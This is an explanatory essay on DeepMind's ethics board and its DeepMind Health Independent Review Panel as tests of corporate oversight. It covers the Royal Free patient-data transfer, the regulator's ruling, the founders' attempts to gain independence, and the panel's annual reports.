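# DeepMind's ethics board and the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel as tests of oversight

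## What the two bodies were and what they were meant to oversee

DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 and would not disclose the price, but press reports summarised by the news agency AFP in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put it at $400 million to $500 million. When Google reorganised under a new holding company, Alphabet, in 2015, DeepMind remained a separate legal entity within the group.

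DeepMind's founders sold the company on the condition that Google accept an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's AI. The Center for Journalism Ethics, in *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, called this the most striking element of the acquisition. The ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board. Google had just bought seven robotics companies, one of which held US military contracts, so people were guessing at everything from robot armies to better search results. Neither Google nor DeepMind has since published the board's membership. Later accounts link the board to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis refers to an "AGI safety board", and an unpublished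 contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, reportedly gives the board control of any AGI that DeepMind builds.

DeepMind publicly announced its second oversight body, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, in February 2016, when it launched its health division, DeepMind Health. The panel had nine members, whom the company called Independent Reviewers. Julian Huppert, a former MP, chaired it, and its members included Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*. Its only fixed duty was to publish an annual report. Its remit covered only DeepMind Health, and the panel stated in its first report that it had no role in reviewing DeepMind's partner hospitals (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017).

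The division's main product was Streams, a phone app for hospital staff. It dealt first with acute kidney injury, sudden kidney damage that affects 13 to 18 per cent of people admitted to hospital and causes few early symptoms. Doctors detect it mainly from a rise in blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear quickly. NHS England had already introduced a standard algorithm that detects such a rise by comparing a new result with the patient's baseline, but hours or even days could pass before a clinician found time to look up the result. Streams sent the alert straight to a clinician's phone, together with the patient's history. It did not use AI, although DeepMind expected to add AI-driven alerts later. The division did use machine learning in its research, on eye scans with Moorfields Eye Hospital and on radiotherapy planning with University College London Hospitals.

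DeepMind's secret ethics board reportedly had sweeping authority over a technology that did not yet exist. The public Independent Review Panel could only report and make recommendations, mostly about a piece of hospital software.

Both bodies are different from DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit the company opened in 2017 to research AI's social effects. They are also different from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that DeepMind, Google and other technology companies founded in 2016 to develop good practice across the industry.

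The main public dates in the history of the two bodies are these:

- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind and accepts the ethics board.
- February 2016: DeepMind launches DeepMind Health and announces the panel.
- July 2017: the panel publishes its first annual report.
- June 2018: the panel publishes its second and last.
- November 2018: DeepMind announces that the Streams team will move to a new Google division, Google Health, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Merges DeepMind Health App With Other AI Efforts*. A news story that BIIA reposted as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* adds that the panel will close.
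- September 2019: the health team formally joins Google Health, according to DeepMind (2019).

### The Royal Free affair

The episode that made DeepMind Health notorious began before the division or its panel existed. In July 2015 clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a large hospital group, approached DeepMind about building software using the trust's patient data. The most detailed early account is *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017). Powles and Hodson were critics, and Hodson had broken the story as a journalist, but the paper quotes the contracts closely, and the regulator later upheld its complaint that patients had not known what was happening.

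On 29 September 2015 the trust signed an eight-page information sharing agreement with Google UK Limited, which would act through DeepMind. The agreement covered alerts for kidney injury, as well as diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". Powles and Hodson found no clause that ruled out using AI on the records or kept the records separate from the other personal data Google held.

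The trust then sent DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients in October and November 2015. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's summary of *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024) describes a one-off transfer of historical records in October and a live feed for new ones at about the same time; Powles and Hodson date the start of the flow to 18 November. The records went back five years and included blood tests, diagnoses, and admissions to critical care and to accident and emergency. No one told the patients or asked for their consent. Neither the trust nor DeepMind consulted the Information Commissioner (ICO), the UK's statutory data protection regulator, or the bodies that regulate health research and medical devices. The only outside check beforehand was an NHS self-assessment form about computer security. The trust did carry out a privacy impact assessment, which is meant to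 catch such problems in advance, but started it about a week after signing the contract. *Private by default* (Mourby, 2025) notes that the trust finished it in January 2016, after the data had moved.

DeepMind announced its work with the Royal Free on 24 February 2016 but did not mention how many records it held. *New Scientist* obtained the agreement and published its contents on 29 April. Google and the trust replied that the project concerned only kidney injury, which by the trust's own figure affects about one inpatient in six. According to Mourby, Google said DeepMind needed everyone's records because no separate dataset of kidney patients existed. For a legal basis, the trust and DeepMind relied on "direct care". Under NHS practice, staff treating a patient can assume consent to share that patient's record. Powles and Hodson thought this could not be defended for people who had never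 had the blood test or who had left the hospital years before. They argued that by the same reasoning DeepMind could hold the records of every NHS patient, since any of them might one day need Streams.

On 10 November 2016 the trust ended its contract with Google UK and signed two replacements with DeepMind, one for services and one for information processing. Powis (2016), the trust's medical director, listed them in a letter that month. DeepMind published its new contracts with light redactions.

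Under the Data Protection Act 1998, responsibility for the original transfer depended on who was the data controller and who was the data processor. A controller decides why and how personal data is processed, and carries the main legal duties and the liability. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The 2015 agreement named the Royal Free as controller and DeepMind as processor, but the roles legally depend on who actually makes the decisions. Powles and Hodson wrote that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, because it was structuring and formatting the dataset with expertise the trust lacked, and because they found no written evidence that it would act only on the trust's instructions.

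The ICO rejected that argument. On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Act. She said in the ICO's *Royal Free* statement (2017) that patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records and that the trust should have been far more open with them. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, her letter to the trust identified breaches of four of the Act's eight principles, covering fair and lawful processing, excessive data, patients' rights and security. The Act allowed her to fine controllers up to £500,000, but she instead asked the trust to sign an undertaking. The undertaking required it to establish a proper legal basis for the project, set out how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an outside audit.

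Denham made no such ruling against DeepMind. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* quotes her letter, which described the hospital trust's relationship with DeepMind as "one of a data controller to a data processor". A lawyer the panel had hired reached the same view. The formal blame therefore fell entirely on the trust, which the panel had no power to review.

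DeepMind still made a partial apology. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that the company had underestimated the NHS and the rules around patient data, and had been wrong to think of its work as technology for clinicians alone. They offered the panel as evidence of better oversight and said that DeepMind had invited its members "long before any regulatory or media criticism". DeepMind publicly announced the panel about two months before the *New Scientist* story but some three months after the records had moved, so the panel had no chance to question the transfer in advance.

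The audit followed in June 2018. Royal Free London announced that the law firm Linklaters had found the trust's use of Streams lawful and had concluded that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app, under the trust's direction. *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018) described the audit as a check on the trust's current arrangements, which is a separate question from whether the 2015 transfer was legal. Linklaters also discussed the testing and treated it as part of direct care. Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, disagreed. In a letter to Denham, she argued that testing an app for safety on 1.6 million identifiable records was not direct care, whatever its eventual purpose (National Data Guardian, 2018). Her more basic objection was to the auditors' test for a breach of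 confidence, which was whether the disclosure would trouble a reasonable clinician's conscience. She thought the patient's expectations should decide. Caldicott could not rule on the law, and in July 2019 the ICO told the trust that it had no outstanding concerns about how Streams was then processing data.

A patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people, but the High Court threw out the claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. The result is weak evidence of how DeepMind behaved. UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains that in a representative action of this kind, the judge has to ask whether even the claimant with the weakest case in the group could succeed.

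### Five questions for an oversight body

Critics have a word for what they suspect in arrangements like these. Ethics-washing means using ethical bodies or ethical language to look accountable without accepting real constraint. As a charge it is hard to prove, since it concerns motives, and a perfectly sincere founder can set up a board that has no power. It is more useful to ask how the body works:

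1. What can it see? The terms of the 2015 agreement stayed private for seven months. A reviewer with nothing but DeepMind's announcement of February 2016 would have taken Streams for a modest kidney project.
2. Who appoints it, and who pays it? Members who owe their seats to the company may hesitate to embarrass it, and a company can starve a body of money without ever closing it.
3. Can it bind the company? Some bodies can stop a project and others can only advise. Denham could have imposed a fine, which gave the trust a reason to sign her undertaking.
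4. Does the public learn what it found? The ICO published its letter and the undertaking on the day it announced its ruling.
5. Does it survive a change of control? The ethics board came out of one such change, Google's purchase of DeepMind. The panel faced another when the health division moved to Google.

Panel members and DeepMind reportedly disagreed about how much the panel could see, who should appoint and pay its members, and whether its conclusions should bind the company.

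## The ethics board as reporters and a biographer describe it

Outsiders have no charter, minutes or membership list for the ethics board, so they know it mostly from recollections of varying quality. Suleyman spoke about the board in public several times in its first years. Private emails from the period have since become public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, brought against OpenAI, the rival lab he co-founded. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, so his biography is the fullest inside account, but it relies heavily on Hassabis, who has a stake in the story. The most important claim, that the board has a legal right to control DeepMind's AGI, comes from a journalist's single unnamed source.

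### The secrecy over membership

The public first heard of the board in January 2014, through a leak to the technology news site The Information. Later that year, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* covered the subject, drawing on a magazine profile of Hassabis. Neither Google nor DeepMind would say who would sit on the board. Lin and Selinger had already remarked that people naturally gossip when they lack information.

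Suleyman came closest to explaining the board in June 2015, at a machine learning event in London. Mizroch (2015), in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, reported that he would not discuss the board's members, how they were chosen, how the board would operate or what powers it would have, but promised that "we will make it public in due course". Mizroch also reported a second condition of the 2014 sale, which barred Google from letting anyone use DeepMind's AI work for military or intelligence purposes.

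When someone asked why Google was keeping the membership secret, Suleyman answered "That's what I said to Larry", referring to Google co-founder Larry Page, and said he completely agreed. In Mizroch's version, Suleyman had argued for disclosure inside the company and lost. Nature World News (2016) reported the same answer to a different question, about what gave Google the right to pick the members without any oversight. That would make it a more serious complaint, about Google's control of appointments. Mizroch's version is probably more reliable, because Mizroch wrote within days of the event and Nature World News a year and a half later. It also fits with Suleyman's promise to publish.

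Google has given few public reasons for its secrecy about the board. Suleyman said "Fundamentally we remain a corporation" and called the matter extremely complex, and a Google spokeswoman declined to comment. A year earlier, Google had been more open about its advisory council on the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove links about them. As Mizroch pointed out, Google named that council's members and opened its meetings to the public, although Google's own chairman and chief legal officer led it. Corporate habit therefore explains little of the secrecy about the ethics board.

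Shead (2016) found that both companies were still refusing to name anyone on the board in March 2016, and the *Guardian* could not get any names in January 2017 either. Shead (2019), in an article that NoonPost published in Arabic, reports that Suleyman described the board at a TechCrunch conference in December 2016 as a continuing internal body that oversaw some of DeepMind's efforts. He said the board was concerned with general-purpose learning systems and that the risks it had originally considered were decades away. DeepMind was setting up other mechanisms for near-term problems, presumably including the health panel.

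### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, published in *1843* magazine in March 2019, made the most specific claim about the board's powers. It reported that the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the acquisition, would give the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Senior barristers in London drew up the agreement as part of an arrangement to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property.

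Hodson spoke to 25 people for the article, most of them anonymously, but his account of the contract comes from one of them, "a person familiar with the transaction". The same person told him that the board was more than a cosmetic concession and gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. Another source, close to both companies, said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that it had cared about ethical oversight since its beginnings.

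Hodson, who broke the Royal Free story, had a good record on DeepMind's contracts. He had the document for that story, but he quoted no clause from the ethics board agreement. The agreement's existence is fairly credible, since a reporter can check a title and a date with more than one person, but its legal strength is one person's opinion. Nobody from Google, which would have lost by the contract, gave an interpretation of it.

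If the source described the contract correctly, the board's power begins only once there is AGI, and Hodson's article doesn't say who decides when that has happened or by what test. Until then, Google could use everything short of AGI. Hodson gave the example of the health division, which Google had absorbed a few months earlier. He took that as a sign that the outer parts of DeepMind were vulnerable, and wondered whether Google would apply the same logic to the AGI work.

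Three founders who sit on a board that controls their own invention are well placed to resist their parent company, but they are much less useful as a check on themselves. As Hodson describes it, the agreement is closer to a founders' veto than to outside oversight, although he did not learn who else had a seat or how many votes the founders held.

Hodson thought Hassabis had other sources of leverage anyway. Many employees felt more loyalty to him than to Google, and Google would rather have had them working at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's scientific successes also brought Google good publicity. But DeepMind's finances weakened his position. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. It depended on Alphabet, its only shareholder, to cover its losses each year.

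### The meeting at SpaceX

Mallaby's biography describes a less formidable body, which he calls the AGI safety board. It met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and reached no conclusions. Musk ended the attempt by founding OpenAI later that year.

*The control key* (2023), a *TIME* article carried by Readly, reports that Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory and suggested adding artificial intelligence to the list of things that might wipe out civilisation. Musk was silent for almost a minute, then invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it. According to the article, the ethics board met only once, at SpaceX, and those present included Musk, Hassabis, Page, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Musk came away thinking the whole thing was worthless, the article says. *Ego, fear and money*, by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), also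 reports that the board never met again.

Such a group would struggle to agree on what to do about AI because its members disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Page and Musk had already fallen out over that question. Metz and colleagues place one of their arguments at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, a month before the board met. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk, testifying in his case against OpenAI in April 2026, said his worries had crystallised during a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk was under oath, but he was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft and had a strong reason to present himself as the man who took the danger seriously. Still, the quarrel was on record long before the trial.

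The emails from the lawsuit are better evidence than memory, and they complicate Mallaby's account of how the board ended. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 suggesting that someone other than Google should develop advanced AI first. A month later he sent Musk a plan for a lab, with Musk as one of five people governing it, and Musk agreed to all of it. Before the launch in December, Musk urged his partners to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google or Facebook was spending.

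The plan for a rival lab was therefore well under way when the board met. Mallaby may well be right that OpenAI ended the board, since DeepMind could hardly keep discussing its research with a competitor's co-founder. But OpenAI can't have begun as a response to the board's failure, because Musk had agreed to help build it more than a month before he hosted Google and DeepMind at his offices to discuss safety. The emails don't establish whether Hassabis or Page knew about the plan.

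Hassabis continued the argument in private on 2 January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, when he emailed Musk to dispute the idea that making AI open would make it safe. Internal Tech Emails has reproduced the message. In December 2018 Musk wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". Musk had attended the only ethics board meeting that anyone has described, and he evidently did not think that a board was restraining Hassabis's pursuit of AGI.

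### Whether the accounts describe one board

Hodson and Mallaby agree that the founders demanded the board as a condition of selling the company, that its purpose concerned AGI, and that the founders wanted a say over the technology after giving up ownership of it. Their accounts otherwise differ. Hodson describes a board established by contract, with the founders among its members, and wrote about it in 2019 as an existing body. Mallaby describes a group of powerful people, several of them outsiders, that met once and then lapsed.

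The remaining evidence doesn't quite fit either. Suleyman said in December 2016 that the board was continuing and was internal, which doesn't describe the group at SpaceX. In *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), Silicon Republic cited the *Guardian* and dated the board's first meeting to early 2016, after Musk had left to start OpenAI.

The contract may have created the board, which the companies first tried to fill with eminent outsiders. After that failed, a smaller internal group may have taken over the title while the contract stayed in force. This reading would explain Suleyman's wording, the date in early 2016 and the founders' seats in 2019. It might also help explain why the promised list of names never appeared, because after December 2015 the list would have included a competitor. No document or named witness confirms this reconstruction,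 and the two accounts could equally describe two bodies that people later confused. Most writers call both "the ethics board", which makes the evidence look more solid than it is.

### Project Mario

After the SpaceX meeting, DeepMind's founders tried to replace the board with something stronger, in an effort known as Project Mario. Mallaby's biography is the main source for it. The founders proposed a nine-seat board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members.

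DeepMind, Alphabet and the independent members would each have had three votes, so neither company could have carried a decision alone, and the independent members would have decided if the two disagreed. That would have been a real limit on Alphabet, which as sole owner could otherwise do what it liked. But if the companies agreed, they could have outvoted the independent members six to three, so outsiders could not have stopped them from, for example, releasing a profitable product too soon. How independent those three members were would also have depended on who appointed them.

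The plan got as far as a term sheet in 2016, a usually non-binding outline of a deal's main points that precedes the full contract. Then Sundar Pichai, who had become chief executive of Google in 2015, objected. Hodson's article helps to explain why one executive's opposition mattered so much. He described Page, then head of Alphabet, as a sympathiser and the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, so DeepMind's autonomy depended largely on Page's goodwill. Pichai took over from Page at Alphabet in December 2019.

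The founders also prepared to leave. Their plan called for $5 billion, of which Hoffman, who had been at the SpaceX meeting, pledged $1 billion. Hodson reported that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted about thirteen years, but computing costs were bound to grow, and outside Google, DeepMind would have had to pay for computing power it was used to getting from its parent. It would also have had to deal with Alphabet's ownership of its existing work, a problem the Review Agreement ought to have helped with.

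If the agreement already gave DeepMind solid control of AGI, the founders had little need to spend years negotiating for a new board, and even less need to raise billions for an exit. That is the strongest reason to doubt that the agreement had the legal force Hodson's source ascribed to it. The founders knew the agreement best, and they may have thought it insufficient because they also wanted control of the many things short of AGI that it did not cover, or because they doubted that a court would enforce it against the company that paid all of DeepMind's bills.

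The walk-out never happened. Metz and colleagues report that there was an attempt to break away in 2017 and that Google responded by raising the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, who stayed. A source close to DeepMind told Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with all their money from the sale. Hodson thought money mattered to Hassabis only as a means to his work, but it may have mattered more to the staff he would have had to take with him.

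The talks continued until late April 2021, when Alphabet called them off. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this in May, and Singh (2021) summarised its findings in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* DeepMind's managers had proposed several options over the years, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. The *Journal*'s report supports the outline of Mallaby's account, in which DeepMind's leaders campaigned for independence for years and Google finally refused. Singh's summary does not mention the nine seats, the term sheet or Hoffman's pledge, so Mallaby remains the source for those details.

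The *Journal* also reported that, instead of gaining independence, DeepMind would have its work reviewed by an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. Five years earlier, in 2016, the founders had asked for a board on which Alphabet held a third of the seats. Nobody mentioned in 2021 whether the founders' 2014 board still existed. By early 2023 DeepMind also had an internal review committee, chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, but the committee referred its disagreements to DeepMind's own executives to decide.

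### Hassabis's later views on oversight

By Mallaby's account, Hassabis came away with less faith in governance structures and more in personal influence, believing he could do more for safety from a senior position inside Google than through a board. This view has some merit, since Mallaby reports that the SpaceX board achieved nothing, and a formal right is of little use to people who depend on the other side for money and computers. But someone who had lost the negotiation would be likely to say the same. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the biography, offers the less strategic explanation that Hassabis resigned himself to giving up significant control because he would rather be a scientist.

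A safeguard of this kind depends on one person keeping his position. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its other main AI lab. He became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and told staff that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and reports to Pichai. Hassabis may have more time to influence how Google handles AGI, but he no longer has day-to-day charge of the people building it.

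By then he had returned to formal structures, this time outside the company. In July 2026 he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a standards body for the most advanced AI models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers under the supervision of a government agency. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for a tendency to deceive and for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. Industry would provide most of the funding.

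Hassabis's proposal is often described as having a majority-independent board. That detail comes from Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which was based on an interview with him. In his own text, Hassabis wrote only that the board "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, which could also be true of a board with an industry majority. If he intends an independent majority, the proposal goes well beyond Project Mario, because the outsiders could outvote the companies even when the companies agreed.

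The companies quickly took up Hassabis's proposal but changed it. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of the proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs had first wanted federal oversight but now reportedly planned a body of their own. People familiar with the plan had told The Information (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*) that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the companies would keep the industry-funded body in Hassabis's model but leave out the regulator above it.

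## What the health panel's own reports show

The health panel left a much fuller written record than the ethics board. It published most of its experts' findings as appendices to its two annual reports, and DeepMind replied formally to both.

### Members, money and terms

Suleyman chose all nine reviewers himself. In his introduction to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's first report, he wrote that he had wanted people "who could be angry and critical" and had not known any of the nine before he appointed them. The members gave a slightly different account in the same report, writing that none of them had worked with him and many had never met him, which implies that a few had. They called this way of picking members ad hoc and said that future appointments would need more thought.

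In other ways the members had a lot of freedom. They could speak to the press whenever they liked, and they signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, although Suleyman admitted DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing. They elected their own chair, set their own agenda and hired outside experts without asking DeepMind. The company gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and the experts. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind raised the budget when they asked, but the panel would have had no other source of money if DeepMind had refused.

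The members at first worked unpaid, as a sign of independence, and some lost money by doing so. They told DeepMind that this could not last and considered four options: a fee from DeepMind, a fee from an outside foundation, a donation to charity for each member's work, or no change. They thought a foundation would be more independent but worried that people would ask why a third party wanted to save DeepMind money, so they preferred the fee from DeepMind. In DeepMind Health's formal reply, *Independent Reviewers*, the company agreed to pay each member £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS. The total for nine members is about £55,400, which is more than the panel's original budget but too little to stop someone like the editor of *The Lancet* from speaking out.

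The new appointment rules were a bigger concession. Under the terms that the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel set out in 2018, its chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members together, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Suleyman, who picked the first members, had held that title when he launched DeepMind Health, so the rules gave his own office a veto over their successors. The panel had asked for three-year terms, but new members would start with one year, which DeepMind could extend.

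At DeepMind's request, the panel also agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice of anything it meant to publish outside its annual report, and a chance to respond. The rule didn't let DeepMind block publication, and many auditors and journalists offer something similar. But in a fast-moving scandal, the company would hear the panel's conclusions a week before the public.

### The 2017 report

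The panel could not cover everything in its first year, so it picked five subjects: law and data, security, clinical value, patient involvement, and the wider effects on hospitals. It left DeepMind Health's business model for later.

The panel got quotes from three firms for a security review and hired First Base Technologies, whose analysts worked over two weeks and visited the datacentre. They found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium severity. Eight of the low-severity ones were in the interface through which Streams exchanged data with other systems, and two were in the app. The medium-severity one concerned files on some servers that any user on the network could supposedly alter. DeepMind Health replied that a person would first have to log in to the server, which very few people could do, but promised to reduce the number of such files.

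This is good evidence that DeepMind stored the records securely, but First Base tested only the systems that DeepMind fully controlled. The complaint was that DeepMind held the records at all, and nobody had seriously accused it of leaving them open to hackers.

The clinical experts were encouraging about the technology but thought DeepMind had underestimated how hard it would be to introduce in hospitals. Most hospitals, for example, lacked the Royal Free's dedicated team for answering kidney alerts. Hu-Tech, a consultancy on how people use equipment, found that clinicians couldn't work the app in surgical gloves and might start ignoring alerts if they received too many. The panel itself pointed out that Streams would record how quickly each doctor responded, and that managers could use those records to judge staff and lawyers could use them in court.

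The panel was much milder about the Royal Free. It raised one concern, "the lack of clarity" in the 2015 agreement, and added that DeepMind and the trust had since corrected this. In the same chapter it commended DeepMind for publishing its contracts, building a tamper-proof log of how data is used, and creating simulated patient records for testing. The simulated records were an improvement because they would let developers test software without using anyone's medical history. But the panel did not say whether DeepMind should have accepted 1.6 million real patient records.

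The panel did not discover the transfer either; journalists did, and the panel's own report traces the new contract to the criticism in *New Scientist*. According to Powles and Hodson, the panel first met in June 2016, more than a month after the magazine's story, and by the end of January 2017 it had published no minutes and no member had publicly raised a concern. They thought people "hand-chosen by DeepMind" were unlikely to disagree fundamentally with the company, and that such a board might crowd out more sceptical critics. They acknowledged, however, that the board could gain access to internal data that outsiders could not.

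In May 2017, two months before the panel's first report, DeepMind made a formal complaint about Powles and Hodson's paper. The complaint cited the panel, which DeepMind called a "respected group of public figures", as evidence of the company's openness to questions.

### The dispute over DeepMind's legal role

The panel commissioned a legal opinion on the transfer from Peter Wainman, a technology and data lawyer at Mills & Reeve. It asked him whether DeepMind had been a data controller or a data processor, whether DeepMind had broken the Data Protection Act or breached confidence, and whether the redactions in its published contracts were appropriate. DeepMind gave him the unredacted documents and offered to answer questions. According to the panel's summary, he concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor and found no evidence that it had broken its agreement with the trust or breached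 confidence. He also thought DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its other data.

The panel published its security, clinical and ergonomic reviews but only a summary of Wainman's opinion, so outsiders could not examine his reasoning. It then treated any remaining legal problem as the Royal Free's responsibility and wrote, "we will not comment further". The panel had not discussed the matter with the hospital trust because it had no remit over the trust.

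Powles and Hodson had supported their case for joint control with an example from the ICO's guidance, in which a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm decides the overall purpose, but the tracking company uses its own secret methods to decide what data to collect and how to analyse it, so it is more than a processor. They compared the Royal Free to the rental firm and DeepMind to the tracking company.

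DeepMind complained to the journal that had published the paper, alleging 37 errors. Six DeepMind staff and advisers signed the complaint, which the journal's editor printed in full in *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018). DeepMind argued that a controller decides why data is used and a processor may decide how, for example by choosing the computer systems. The ICO's guidance listed seven decisions that belong to the controller, including which data to collect, about whom, and how long to keep it. DeepMind maintained that the Royal Free had made all seven.

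DeepMind also quoted a clause from the 2015 agreement under which the processor "will act in accordance with the Data Controller's instructions". This seriously weakens the argument of Powles and Hodson, who had found no such undertaking. The same clause let DeepMind use the data only to provide the services in the agreement, but the agreement defined those services so broadly that the clause restricted DeepMind less than it appears to.

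In *Response to DeepMind*, Powles and Hodson (2018) looked beyond the contract to what had happened in practice. They had asked the Royal Free, under freedom of information law, for the instructions it had given DeepMind, and the trust could produce only the original agreement. They also reported that DeepMind applied in October 2015 for ethics approval to use machine learning on the data and received it the next month. DeepMind said it never did this work, which would have needed a separate contract. But the application suggests that DeepMind had its own ideas about what the records were for, and deciding that is the data controller's job.

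The regulator, the ICO, sided with DeepMind. Powles and Hodson complained that it had accepted DeepMind's description of itself without giving evidence for it. This is a bit unfair to Denham, who also gave her own view of the Royal Free's role in her letter, as quoted by A&O Shearman. But Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, had also expressed doubts in October 2016, when she wrote that the contract seemed to contain elements of an agreement between two controllers.

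Wainman's answer was therefore probably right as a prediction of the regulator's decision, and it determined who was liable under the 1998 Act. The IAPP (2017), a professional association for privacy specialists, pointed out that the EU's new data protection law (GDPR) would give processors more responsibility from May 2018. Under those rules, DeepMind might have shared the blame.

The opinion is weaker evidence about how the project actually ran. Whether a hospital directs its contractor depends partly on what the hospital does, and neither the panel's remit nor Wainman's brief covered the Royal Free. The trust's failure to produce any instructions suggests that its role should have been examined.

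The question the panel asked its lawyer mattered less than whether DeepMind had met the standard set by the panel's own chair, Julian Huppert. He wrote in the same report that "good enough" was not good enough for a company so close to Google, and that DeepMind should meet higher standards than others. By that standard, it hardly matters whether the law made DeepMind or the hospital responsible for telling patients. DeepMind knew it was receiving the records of people who had not been told, and the panel could have criticised it for going ahead.

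### The 2018 report

The panel wanted to do more than react to press stories, so for its second report it wrote twelve principles by which to judge DeepMind Health every year. It intended them to go beyond the law and to apply to any health technology company. Six were about patients and products. The people and hospitals who supply data should benefit from it, and the company should consult the public, protect privacy, keep data secure, design products that are safe to use and produce evidence that they work. The other six were about how the company behaves as a business. It should obey the spirit of the law, including on tax, encourage competition, avoid excessive profits from the public sector, be open about its contracts, treat its staff well, and let them raise concerns without fear.

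DeepMind assessed itself first, and some of its answers avoided the harder parts. It described its legal and safety teams when answering on obeying the law, but did not mention tax. It promised to charge hospitals a fair fee when answering on profit, but did not mention open-book contracts, in which the customer can see the supplier's costs. The panel printed these answers without grading them. The panel's own chapters covered ten of the principles, and it relied entirely on DeepMind's account for the two about staff. This was a significant gap, because employees would probably be the first to know if DeepMind misused patient data.

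The panel's strongest criticism was that it could not tell how DeepMind Health meant to make money. It discussed this with the company in detail and learned that DeepMind had not settled some of the questions. It listed several possibilities: DeepMind might learn from the NHS and earn its profits abroad, build Alphabet's reputation, attract customers to Google's cloud storage, or simply want to do good. The panel saw no sign that DeepMind planned to sell data or use it for advertising, and the contracts it had read restricted how DeepMind could use data. It warned that people would suspect a hidden motive unless DeepMind explained itself.

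The panel also worried about monopoly. Hospitals often find it hard to leave a software supplier once their records and routines depend on it, and the panel did not want them to stay with DeepMind after it had stopped being the best choice. It was partly reassured by DeepMind's use of FHIR, an open standard that lets different medical systems exchange data, and by its plan to build Streams from parts that a hospital could swap for a competitor's. Moorfields also kept control of the eye scan data that DeepMind had cleaned up, and could share it with others. These were sensible precautions, although the panel was relying partly on what DeepMind planned to do.

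The panel also found that one of DeepMind's projects appeared to contradict a promise on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The project, on breast cancer screening, began in November 2017 with scans from about 7,500 women. It was going to use a Google cloud service, and Google's own health researchers were partners in it. The risk to patients was small, because the scans carried no names or other identifying details and the panel thought Google's cloud was very secure. But read literally, the promise was false, and the panel asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "never be connected" meant.

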